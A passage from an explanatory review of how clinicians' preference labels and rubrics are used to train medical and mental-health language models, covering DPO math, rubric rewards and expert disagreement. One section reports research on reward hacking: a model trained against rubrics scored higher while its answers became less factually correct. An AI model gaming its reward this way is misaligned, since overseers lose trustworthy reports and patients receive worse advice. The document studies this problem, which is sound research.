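The paper concludes that surface features (length, clarity and completeness) explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) do, but the two groups overlap heavily. Their separate values add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 for all the features together. Surface features add about 0.18 to what safety features already explain, and safety features add about 0.14 to what surface features explain. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could belong to either group. Good answers tend to be accurate, clear and complete at once, and a regression on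 observed choices cannot separate these qualities.

It is also doubtful that completeness is a surface feature. An answer about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is unsafe because it is incomplete. MOOVE's own scale counts omitting a key constraint as a notable problem, and other medical evaluations treat omissions as a major source of harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses 12,747 annotations by 29 physicians of how beneficial or harmful particular actions would be, and includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that the systems tested on that benchmark gave recommendations with potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six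 models, with average harm between 0.79 and 2.28 from omissions and no higher than 0.61 from bad recommendations, though a language model did the scoring. If a clinician prefers the more complete answer because it contains a warning that the other lacks, the choice is about safety, even though the regression attributes it to a surface feature.

The near-zero result for refusal and escalation is also limited evidence of what clinicians prefer, because both behaviours were too rare to explain many choices, whatever clinicians think of them. When the team split the data by prompt length, under 2% of answers in either half refused, and under 2% told the user to seek urgent care. The result therefore does not show whether clinicians would penalise over-refusal.

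Of the surface features of an answer, length has the clearest effect on which one experts choose. Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. Long answers also failed more often, with clinicians giving 49.7% of them a harmlessness score of −1 or −2, compared with 22.6% of short ones. Difficult cases probably explain some of this, since they call for longer answers and produce more mistakes. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no correlation (0.01). Clinicians may find errors harder to spot in a long answer, or length itself may impress them.

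In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians entered their own questions and recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. They cited depth, detail and clarity as reasons more often than factual accuracy, but the ranking of the models stayed stable after the researchers controlled for length and formatting. Style may therefore decide many individual choices without changing which models rank highest.

### Why the model ranking is weaker evidence

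*Preferred, Not Safer* also compares whole models. Clinicians preferred OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B most, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or −2, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference. The paper's conclusion highlights this gap of 10.8 percentage points, but the two models did not necessarily answer the same questions. Specialties chose which models to test, and only models that accept images received the electrocardiograms, on which almost 90% of answers failed.

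The correlation between preference and harm across models is also hard to interpret. One of the paper's charts gives it as −0.61, but the figures in its main results, which list 12 of the 13 models, give a correlation of −0.06 between preference strength and harmlessness failures, or practically none. Rankings of this kind also depend heavily on the questions and the competing models. GPT-4o came last of those 12 models but was among the top three on MedArena.

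Comparisons within a single clinician avoid most of these problems, because the question and the rater are the same for both answers. They support a narrower conclusion than the ranking does. Clinicians often see no difference in safety between the two answers, but when they do, they usually choose the one they consider safer. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues reported the same gap between preference and safety from 18,685 judgements in *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier version of the same study. The later data set presumably includes those judgements, so the two versions are not independent evidence.

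### What a model learns from a tied pair

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A model's two answers both advise against it because it raises the risk of bleeding, suggest paracetamol instead, and recommend checking with a pharmacist. Neither lists the warning signs of internal bleeding. A clinician scores both +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy, then picks the longer one because it has clear headings and explains how warfarin works.

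DPO receives only the choice. The log-ratio $h_\theta$ of an answer, which measures how much likelier training has made it, is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \big(\log p_t - \log q_t\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. Say the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. If training makes every token of the chosen answer 1% likelier and every token of the rejected answer 1% less likely, the log-ratios are about +1.99 and −0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

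$$0.1 \times (1.99 + 0.50) = 0.25$$

The implied preference probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The model has improved by DPO's measure, but its medical advice hasn't changed. As with Tsai and Chen's pairs, the model mostly learns from what differs between the two answers. Here they differ in the headings and the explanation of warfarin, not in the warning about ibuprofen.

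A simplified reward shows how this could cause harm elsewhere. Suppose the reward depends only on an answer's safety score $s$ and its level of detail $d$, with weights $a$ and $b$. The probability of the clinician's choice is then

$$\sigma\big(a\,\Delta s + b\,\Delta d\big)$$

In the warfarin pair, $\Delta s$ is zero, so $a$ drops out and the pair can only affect $b$. If many such pairs leave the model with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, then an answer with one more unit of detail has probability $\sigma(1.5 - 1) = 0.62$ of beating an answer that is one point safer. Real reward models don't have two neatly separate features, and in MOOVE's data the pairs won by the safer answer would still push $a$ up, so the ties weaken the training signal for safety but don't remove it.

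### When one word decides which answer is right

Clinicians may also choose an answer purely on safety and still give DPO little information about what made it safer. Two reports on a chest X-ray can be identical except that one puts an abnormality in the left lung and the other puts it in the right. A doctor would choose between them on that word alone, but DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each report, and its loss doesn't identify the word that mattered.

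*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers trained one model with DPO, another with a method that weights pairs by clinical importance, and a third with their own method, FIRE-MPO, which rewards only the phrases that differ between the two answers. All three then scored the same correct X-ray reports, and the researchers recorded which model had most increased the probability of the medical words in each report. The DPO model came first on 14% of reports, the weighted model on 27% and the FIRE-MPO model on 59%. On non-medical words, the DPO model came first most often, with 36%. These percentages count how often each model came first, so the 14% is not the share of DPO's reward that falls on medical words.

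The usual way of building medical pairs can make the problem worse. Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often use a data set's reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own output as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's. When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model this way, it got better at distinguishing chosen from rejected answers and began writing answers of about the reference length, but its medical accuracy did not improve. No clinician had compared the answers in these pairs, so the finding is about how researchers build pairs and doesn't show that clinicians prefer style to correctness.

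The alternative is to edit the model's own answer as little as possible. If the answer contains an error, another model corrects only the wrong phrase, and the corrected version becomes the chosen answer. If the answer is right, the other model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected answer. On a test of questions about medical images, ordinary DPO scored 62.0 with pairs in the short reference style and 64.3 with minimally edited pairs. Using FIRE-MPO's loss on the edited pairs raised the score to 68.1. The edited pairs therefore helped even without the new loss, though the gain was modest and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

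### Relabelling pairs that contradict the safety scores

If clinicians both score answers and choose between them, a developer can correct the choices that conflict with the scores. *Preferred, Not Safer* reversed a clinician's preference whenever the clinician had scored the other answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the Bradley-Terry scores used to rank the models. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. The team used the reversed labels only to rank models, not to train one.

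The rule is crude. Suppose the preferred answer scores +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy, and the other scores +2 and −1. The rule reverses the preference because the second answer is slightly less harmful, even though it is materially inaccurate. Developers would need to decide how to resolve such conflicts before using the rule on training data.

SafeDPO, a training method that *BSO* (2026) and *Suan* (2026) both describe, works in a similar way with a yes-or-no safety label on each answer. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It also adds an extra margin to the loss for pairs that mix safe and unsafe answers, which *BSO* calls a heuristic that does not follow from the method's objective.

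Neither approach changes the labels of tied pairs. In the MOOVE comparisons with full data, reversing contradictions on harmlessness or accuracy would change between 4.0% and 6.1% of labels, while 42% of pairs are tied on harmlessness. The warfarin pair would keep its label under either approach, and so would a pair in which both answers are dangerous. A developer could drop pairs in which both answers score below zero, or have a clinician write a safe answer to replace one of the two, but this requires scores that ordinary preference pairs don't include.

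### Separate labels for safety and helpfulness

Another approach is to stop asking one choice to cover everything. Bai and colleagues already collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate exercises in 2022. Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, gave the two kinds of label different roles in training. As *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) explains, it fits a reward model $r$ to helpfulness preferences and a separate safety model $g$ to harmlessness preferences, then maximises reward under a safety constraint. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the aim is

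$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[g(x,y)] \geq c$$

where $c$ is the lowest acceptable average safety score. During training, the algorithm gives safety more weight while the average is below $c$ and less once the model meets the target. Extra detail can then no longer make up for an average that is too low. But the constraint applies to the average, so a model could still meet it while giving a few very dangerous answers. Somebody also has to choose $c$, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that no comparison of two answers provides.

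Researchers can test how much separate labels help by having people judge the same answers both ways. Annotators for *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a general safety data set, labelled the same question-and-answer pairs once with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and once with a single overall preference. When two answers tie on safety, like the warfarin pair, separate labels help only if annotators can record the tie. Annotators who have to name a safer answer may pick the one they liked better, so the safety data would again reflect style.

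*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses general data and automated judges to show why training on one quality at a time is risky. The starting model gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. DPO on helpfulness pairs alone lowered this to 30.0%, while the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on helpfulness 68.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. DPO on safety pairs alone raised the harmless rate to 90.4%, but the resulting model won on helpfulness only 35.9% of the time.

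The team then built pairs using both labels. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers, chose the safe one with the highest reward, and usually paired it with the lowest-scoring unsafe one. Training on helpfulness and safety prompts together gave a harmless rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4%. Training on them one after the other gave a similar harmless rate but a win rate of 39.6%. Separate labels therefore have to be combined somehow, and the order of training can matter as much as the labels. It is unclear whether these figures would hold in medicine, where a safe answer usually has to contain useful advice and a generic refusal may leave a patient in danger.

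### Scoring answers against a rubric

Rubric-based rewards don't use a choice between two answers. Experts or a model write a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025).

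*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formula for the reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. Ignoring signs, the reward is the combined weight of the positive criteria the answer meets and the negative ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

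For the warfarin question, a rubric might give 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 2 for suggesting a safer painkiller, 3 for listing signs of bleeding, and −5 for recommending a dangerous dose. Both answers in the pair meet the first two criteria and avoid the dangerous dose, so each scores

$$\frac{5 + 2 + 5}{15} = 0.8$$

The two tied answers now receive equal scores. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It therefore doesn't favour either of the tied answers over the other. An answer that also listed the signs of bleeding would score 1, and training would favour it for a medical reason.

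Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, in this way on their 7,034 medical questions. Its score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9% with rubrics that physicians had revised. It reached 21.2% with unrevised rubrics from GPT-5.1, so the revisions added only 1.7 points there, although they added 4.1 on the full benchmark. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model's score rose from 66.1 to 85.3 with the unrevised rubrics but only to 81.7 with the revised ones. That difference may be noise, but it is not evidence that the physicians' revisions made the model safer. Even the unrevised rubrics drew on the physicians' choices, so the comparison measures only the value of their editing. It also can't show whether rubrics work better than pairs, because every version of the training used rubrics.

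Rubrics also let developers choose which expert judgements to trust. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains on the part of HealthBench limited to criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice. This makes the reward more reliable but leaves out matters on which clinicians disagree.

The main weakness of a rubric is that a model can satisfy it without giving a better answer. An answer to the warfarin question could meet every criterion, include a false statement that nobody thought to list, and still get the full score of 1. Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of this in training on medical and scientific questions. In the medical run with their more accurate grader, three leading models compared answers from before and after training. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but favoured the original model on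 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

When GPT-4o-mini, a less accurate grader, graded the medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, so most of this problem came from the grading. The fall in factual correctness with the better grader is harder to explain by grading errors.

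The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding additions. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong. MOOVE's longer answers raise a similar difficulty, because completeness may protect a patient but extra text also leaves more room for error.

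These findings have limits too, because language models made all the judgements, an automated process produced the training rubrics, and the team trained each version only once. Lyu and colleagues' model also improved on a general test that did not use medical rubrics, so its gains probably did not come only from satisfying the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific mistakes, or updating the rubric as the model changes. They have not tested these fixes, and adding criteria would probably require clinicians to read the trained model's answers and write down what went wrong.

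## When experts disagree about what is safe

Safety scores and rubrics provide more information than a simple choice between answers, but they help only if the experts who produce them broadly agree about which answers are safe. In mental health, experts may not agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to score the same 360 chatbot answers and found that one psychiatrist's score poorly predicted another's.

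### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The team wrote fictional messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, addiction, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other problems, varying how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. Each then scored every answer alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote it.

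The team measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from some raters being stricter overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, including variance from raters ranking the answers differently. An ICC of 1 means all raters give each answer the same score. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

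| Factor | ICC | Mean score, rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
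| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability is well into the poor range for every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises it, but only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

On the scales for the two harm factors, 4 means minor omissions or a low chance of harm, and 5 means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content. The averages are high, so the psychiatrists seem to have found most answers fairly safe. When most answers are about equally good, $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is small, and the ICC can be low even if the raters are seldom far apart. A set with more dangerous answers might have produced a higher ICC from the same three people.

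Disagreement also depended on the subject. The team measured it as the average distance of the scores from their mean, in points on the five-point scale. It was 0.60 for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.022$), but it is only 0.14 of a point. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the results it was marginally higher for hallucinations than for suicidal thoughts (0.602 against 0.598). It seems safer to conclude that the psychiatrists differed most over suicide, self-harm and psychosis, where mistakes can be gravest, but only modestly more than over other subjects.

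### Three clinical outlooks

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of what a good answer does. Expert A put safety first and began by asking, "could this hurt someone?" A generally passed answers that avoided direct harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Expert C was most concerned with cultural and social context. A chatbot cannot determine how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to, so C wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

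Jafari and colleagues argue that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that further calibration would not remove the differences. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers analysed them specifically to explain the patterns in the scores, and people asked to account for their ratings can usually find a principle that fits.

Part of the paper's account of C also conflicts with the rating scales. C gave the highest scores of the three raters on the harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78, and on these scales a high score means *less* harm. C was therefore the most lenient rater on danger, though the strictest on empathy and boundaries. The paper instead describes C as seeing the answers as both the least adequate and the most harmful, and treats this as a sign of one coherent outlook. C's ratings could still reflect a coherent outlook, but a different one.

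The boundaries factor, which covers how clearly an answer states what a chatbot can and cannot do, had the lowest reliability. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. C explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and few answers did. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

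The psychiatrists have a real difference of opinion, but the scale made their disagreement worse. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have rated by the missing disclaimer and A by the lack of overstepping, and both readings are reasonable. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about diagnosis, would probably have produced much higher agreement. The psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer is necessary, but the data would have shown that this was what they disagreed about.

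A second statistic for this factor, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.20, where 0 is chance level. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as raters systematically scoring in opposite directions, but a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater's scores fell when another's rose. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little, on average.

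### How far the result reaches

Jafari and colleagues call their finding an existence proof, meaning that in at least one careful study, experts disagreed enough to put averaged labels in doubt. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession, and because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, the study cannot separate the effect of an outlook from that person's habits. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been a week later. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the team later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, but the poll adds little because the article gives no figures.

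The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one reply. Expert B pointed out that the same reply could help one patient and harm another, so each rater has to imagine who is receiving it. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from raters imagining different patients. A longer conversation would tell them more about the patient, but it would also give them more to disagree about.

For preference training, the most important limit is that the psychiatrists scored answers instead of choosing between them. Suppose one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. Their ICC is 0.33, which counts as poor, yet they would make the same choice from any two of the answers. A rater's overall strictness doesn't affect which answer they prefer, so these psychiatrists' pairwise choices might have been considerably more consistent than their scores. On boundaries, though,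 C's scores would leave most comparisons tied. The team has released its data, and if the four models answered the same 90 messages, as the design suggests, anyone could convert the scores into pairwise choices and check.

### What training does with a split vote

Suppose that experts do split over a pair of answers to a suicidal user. Of 100 psychiatrists, 60 firmly prefer answer A, which gives a crisis line at once, and 40 firmly prefer answer B, which first asks what has happened. If all 100 choices go into the training data, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is

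$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g = r(A) - r(B)$ is the gap between the two rewards. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, so

$$g = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

A gap of 0.41 describes someone who finds the answers nearly equal and leans slightly towards A, but none of the 100 psychiatrists holds that view. If each of them would make the same choice 95 times out of 100, the gap would be about +2.9 for the 60 who chose A and −2.9 for the 40 who chose B. The reward model cannot distinguish this divided profession from one in which everyone is nearly indifferent, because both produce the same 60–40 vote.

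The language model trained on this reward doesn't stay close to 60/40 either. The formula for the best model under RLHF, which DPO shares, multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{g/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is

$$e^{0.41/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

If the reference model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would choose A over B about 98% of the time, even though 40 psychiatrists preferred B. The model would reproduce the 60/40 split only at $\beta = 1$. Real training fits many prompts at once and will not reach this result exactly, but it can still produce a model that strongly favours an answer only a small majority of experts preferred.

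Most projects cannot ask 100 psychiatrists. If a developer asks three at random and takes the majority, the label will be A 65% of the time and B 35%. Similar prompts in the same data set will then have opposite labels, depending on which three psychiatrists were asked.

Averaging scores can also misrepresent the raters' judgments. When Rater A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On that scale, a 3 means the answer is slightly over-directive and has a partial disclaimer, which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

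### Why raw agreement misleads

Developers often report agreement as a plain percentage, as OpenAI did when it put agreement among clinicians rating its models' mental health answers at 71% to 77%. Percentages like these sound high, but raters who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians judge whether answers are safe, each says yes half the time, and they agree on 74% of answers. By chance they would agree on 50%, so

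$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.48$$

The two raters' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If both had said yes to 80% of the answers, chance alone would give 68% agreement, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19. This matters for safety labels because most answers from a good model are safe, so two raters can agree on nearly all answers while disagreeing about most of the dangerous ones.

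More categories have the opposite effect, because guesses then match less often. The therapists who agreed on 87% of PsyCoPref pairs were choosing between two answers, so their kappa would be about 0.74. Percentages from studies with different scales therefore can't be compared without working out the chance level for each.

### Clinicians who did agree

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. To check it, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and language models played the users, following ten profiles written by clinicians. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the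 user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI.

Any two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 28% agreement, given how often they used each of the four ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.77, above the team's threshold of 0.70. The closest equivalent from Jafari and colleagues is an alpha of 0.15 for all eight factors pooled.

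So clinicians can agree about suicide risk, at least under some conditions. The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which condition mattered most.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies on many conditions | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, on suicide risk |
| Raters | three psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations | six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company |
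| Task | judge eight broad qualities | answer 30 specific items, which determine the ratings |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, not relevant |
| Preparation | one 90-minute session | training, then feedback after each batch of 30 |

The items probably explain much of this. A reader can check in the transcript whether a chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts, while rating a reply's empathy from 1 to 5 leaves much more room for interpretation. The VERA-MH rubric also settles in advance the question that divided Raters A and C. It classifies a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal with low potential for harm, and a clinician who considers the omission serious still has to mark it that way.

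The conversations also varied more in quality, and raters agree more easily on clear successes and clear failures. Clinicians rated 31% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice and 24% as potentially very harmful, whereas the psychiatrists in the other study gave mostly high safety scores.

Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the rubric, also employed every author and all six clinicians in the study. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and attitudes to risk may have inflated the agreement, and that outside clinicians might not match it. *VERA-MH* (2026), the paper that sets out the evaluation, adds that consensus on best practice is still evolving and that its guidance might change, "even dramatically". An alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that trained people can apply this rubric consistently, but it doesn't show whether psychiatrists elsewhere would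 endorse the rubric.

Even here, the most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between one clinician choosing best practice and another choosing high potential for harm. The rubric makes this more likely because a single serious fault decides the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Clinicians disagreed especially often about guiding users to human care, in 34% of conversations.

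The team also had language models use the same form. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority view is steadier than any one person's and so easier to match, which means this score doesn't make GPT-4o more reliable than a clinician. When the team added GPT-4o to the individual clinicians as another rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. The judges were weaker on the most serious cases, identifying between 77% and 85% of the ratings where the clinicians' consensus was high potential for harm. A developer who used such a judge to label training data would mislabel roughly one in five serious failures.

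### When averaging is legitimate

Whether a developer should average expert labels depends on the experts' role. Coyne draws different conclusions for three labeller roles: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority.

Labellers who extend the designers' judgement are trying to give the answer the designers would have given. The clinicians applying the VERA-MH form were doing something close to this. For this kind of task, it is sensible to use agreement as a check and majority voting to remove noise. A developer can also drop labellers who keep departing from the intended standard, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it screened out candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

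If experts supply evidence about a fact, majority voting has a different justification, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each of three doctors independently has a 70% chance of being right about a drug interaction. The majority is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. This works only if the doctors are better than chance and their mistakes are independent. Expert A told Jafari and colleagues that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy. At that rate, a majority of three would be right 56% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 79%. If the psychiatrists all learned the same mistaken rule in training, adding more of them would not help.

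Research can only partly settle whether a chatbot must always remind people that it is an AI. It could establish how reminders affect users, but someone would still have to weigh reducing over-reliance on chatbots against the risk of driving away people who have no other support. Labels used to make that choice would need authority, which Coyne argues labellers can have only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Three psychiatrists meet neither condition, so their average rating has no special authority, even if they agree closely.

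Psychiatrists know things about vulnerable people that the public does not, so leaving questions about what is safe to a public vote would lose some of that knowledge. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and peer-support workers also have relevant experience, and expect that including them would increase the disagreement.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the labelling into separate dimensions and using a suitable method for each. For a suicidal user, doctors could vote on whether the stated dose is dangerous, and trained raters could check whether the chatbot asked about self-harm. The developer could decide the policy on reminders openly, or put it to a representative panel. Somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts, and Coyne leaves that open. But the split would make it harder for a developer to present its own policy as the experts' verdict. Coyne warns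 of a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a company appears to defer to its labellers while keeping most of the control.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to train on every individual label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two general data sets with three to five labellers per pair. Labellers diverged on 39% of pairs in one set and 24% in the other. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved such things as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and a few were about whether to refuse.

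The team then tested whether the reward gap could identify contested pairs, assuming a smaller gap meant more disagreement. They measured the probability that a random contested pair would be ranked as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two data sets when trained on majority votes, and 0.44 and 0.49 when trained on all the labels. Keeping every vote therefore made the reward model no better at identifying contested pairs, which fits the 60/40 example, since a single number cannot represent the split.

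Their own method gives each answer a distribution of rewards, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and trains it to predict how many labellers will choose each option. If the difference between two answers' rewards is within 0.5, the model predicts a tie, and beyond 1.5 it predicts a strong preference. Consider two distributions for this difference, both of which put A ahead 60% of the time:

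| Mean of the difference | Standard deviation | Strongly prefer A | Strongly prefer B | Tie or slight preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 2.5 | 10 | 54% | 34% | 12% |

The first row shows an indifferent profession and the second a divided one. The spread distinguishes them, which a single gap could not do. A bell curve fits a divided profession imperfectly because the curve has one peak and the profession's opinions have two.

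The method brought a small improvement. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 at spotting contested pairs, and a variant that predicts the full spread of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65 on the one data set that had such ratings. Even a detector that scores 0.65 would miss many contested pairs and flag many ordinary ones. The main method matched Bradley-Terry at predicting which answer labellers preferred. The experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the team did not train a language model with these rewards. It is unknown how the method would perform on clinicians' labels.

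The variant was more useful for finding extreme cases. The team ranked the prompts in WildBench, a general benchmark, by how divisive it predicted the answers would be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed over whether to comply or refuse. In all 21, the benchmark's LLM judge preferred the answer that complied. A developer could use a similar ranking to decide which prompts to send to a larger panel of clinicians.

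A variance still doesn't show who disagrees or why. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, predicts each labeller's judgement separately and lets the developer choose whose judgements count and in what proportion. Jafari and colleagues propose something similar for clinicians, who would state their outlook before they start so that each label can be tagged with it. A crisis line could then give more weight to labels from clinicians whose outlook suits it. Choosing the weights is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. The team has not tested the proposal, which would need several clinicians with each outlook to distinguish shared views from personal quirks.

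They also suggest treating disagreement as a warning that triggers human review or more conservative behaviour. Human review leaves the decision to a person, whereas conservative behaviour favours the view of Expert A, whose first concern was avoiding harm, over that of Expert B, who feared that a cautious, generic reply would end the conversation.

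## What expert preference data has improved

Experts' labels can improve a model even when the experts disagree, as long as the labels are better than those a developer would otherwise use. Researchers have reported large gains from training on data that experts labelled or designed, but most of these studies changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the experts contributed.

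### A fair test of expert labels

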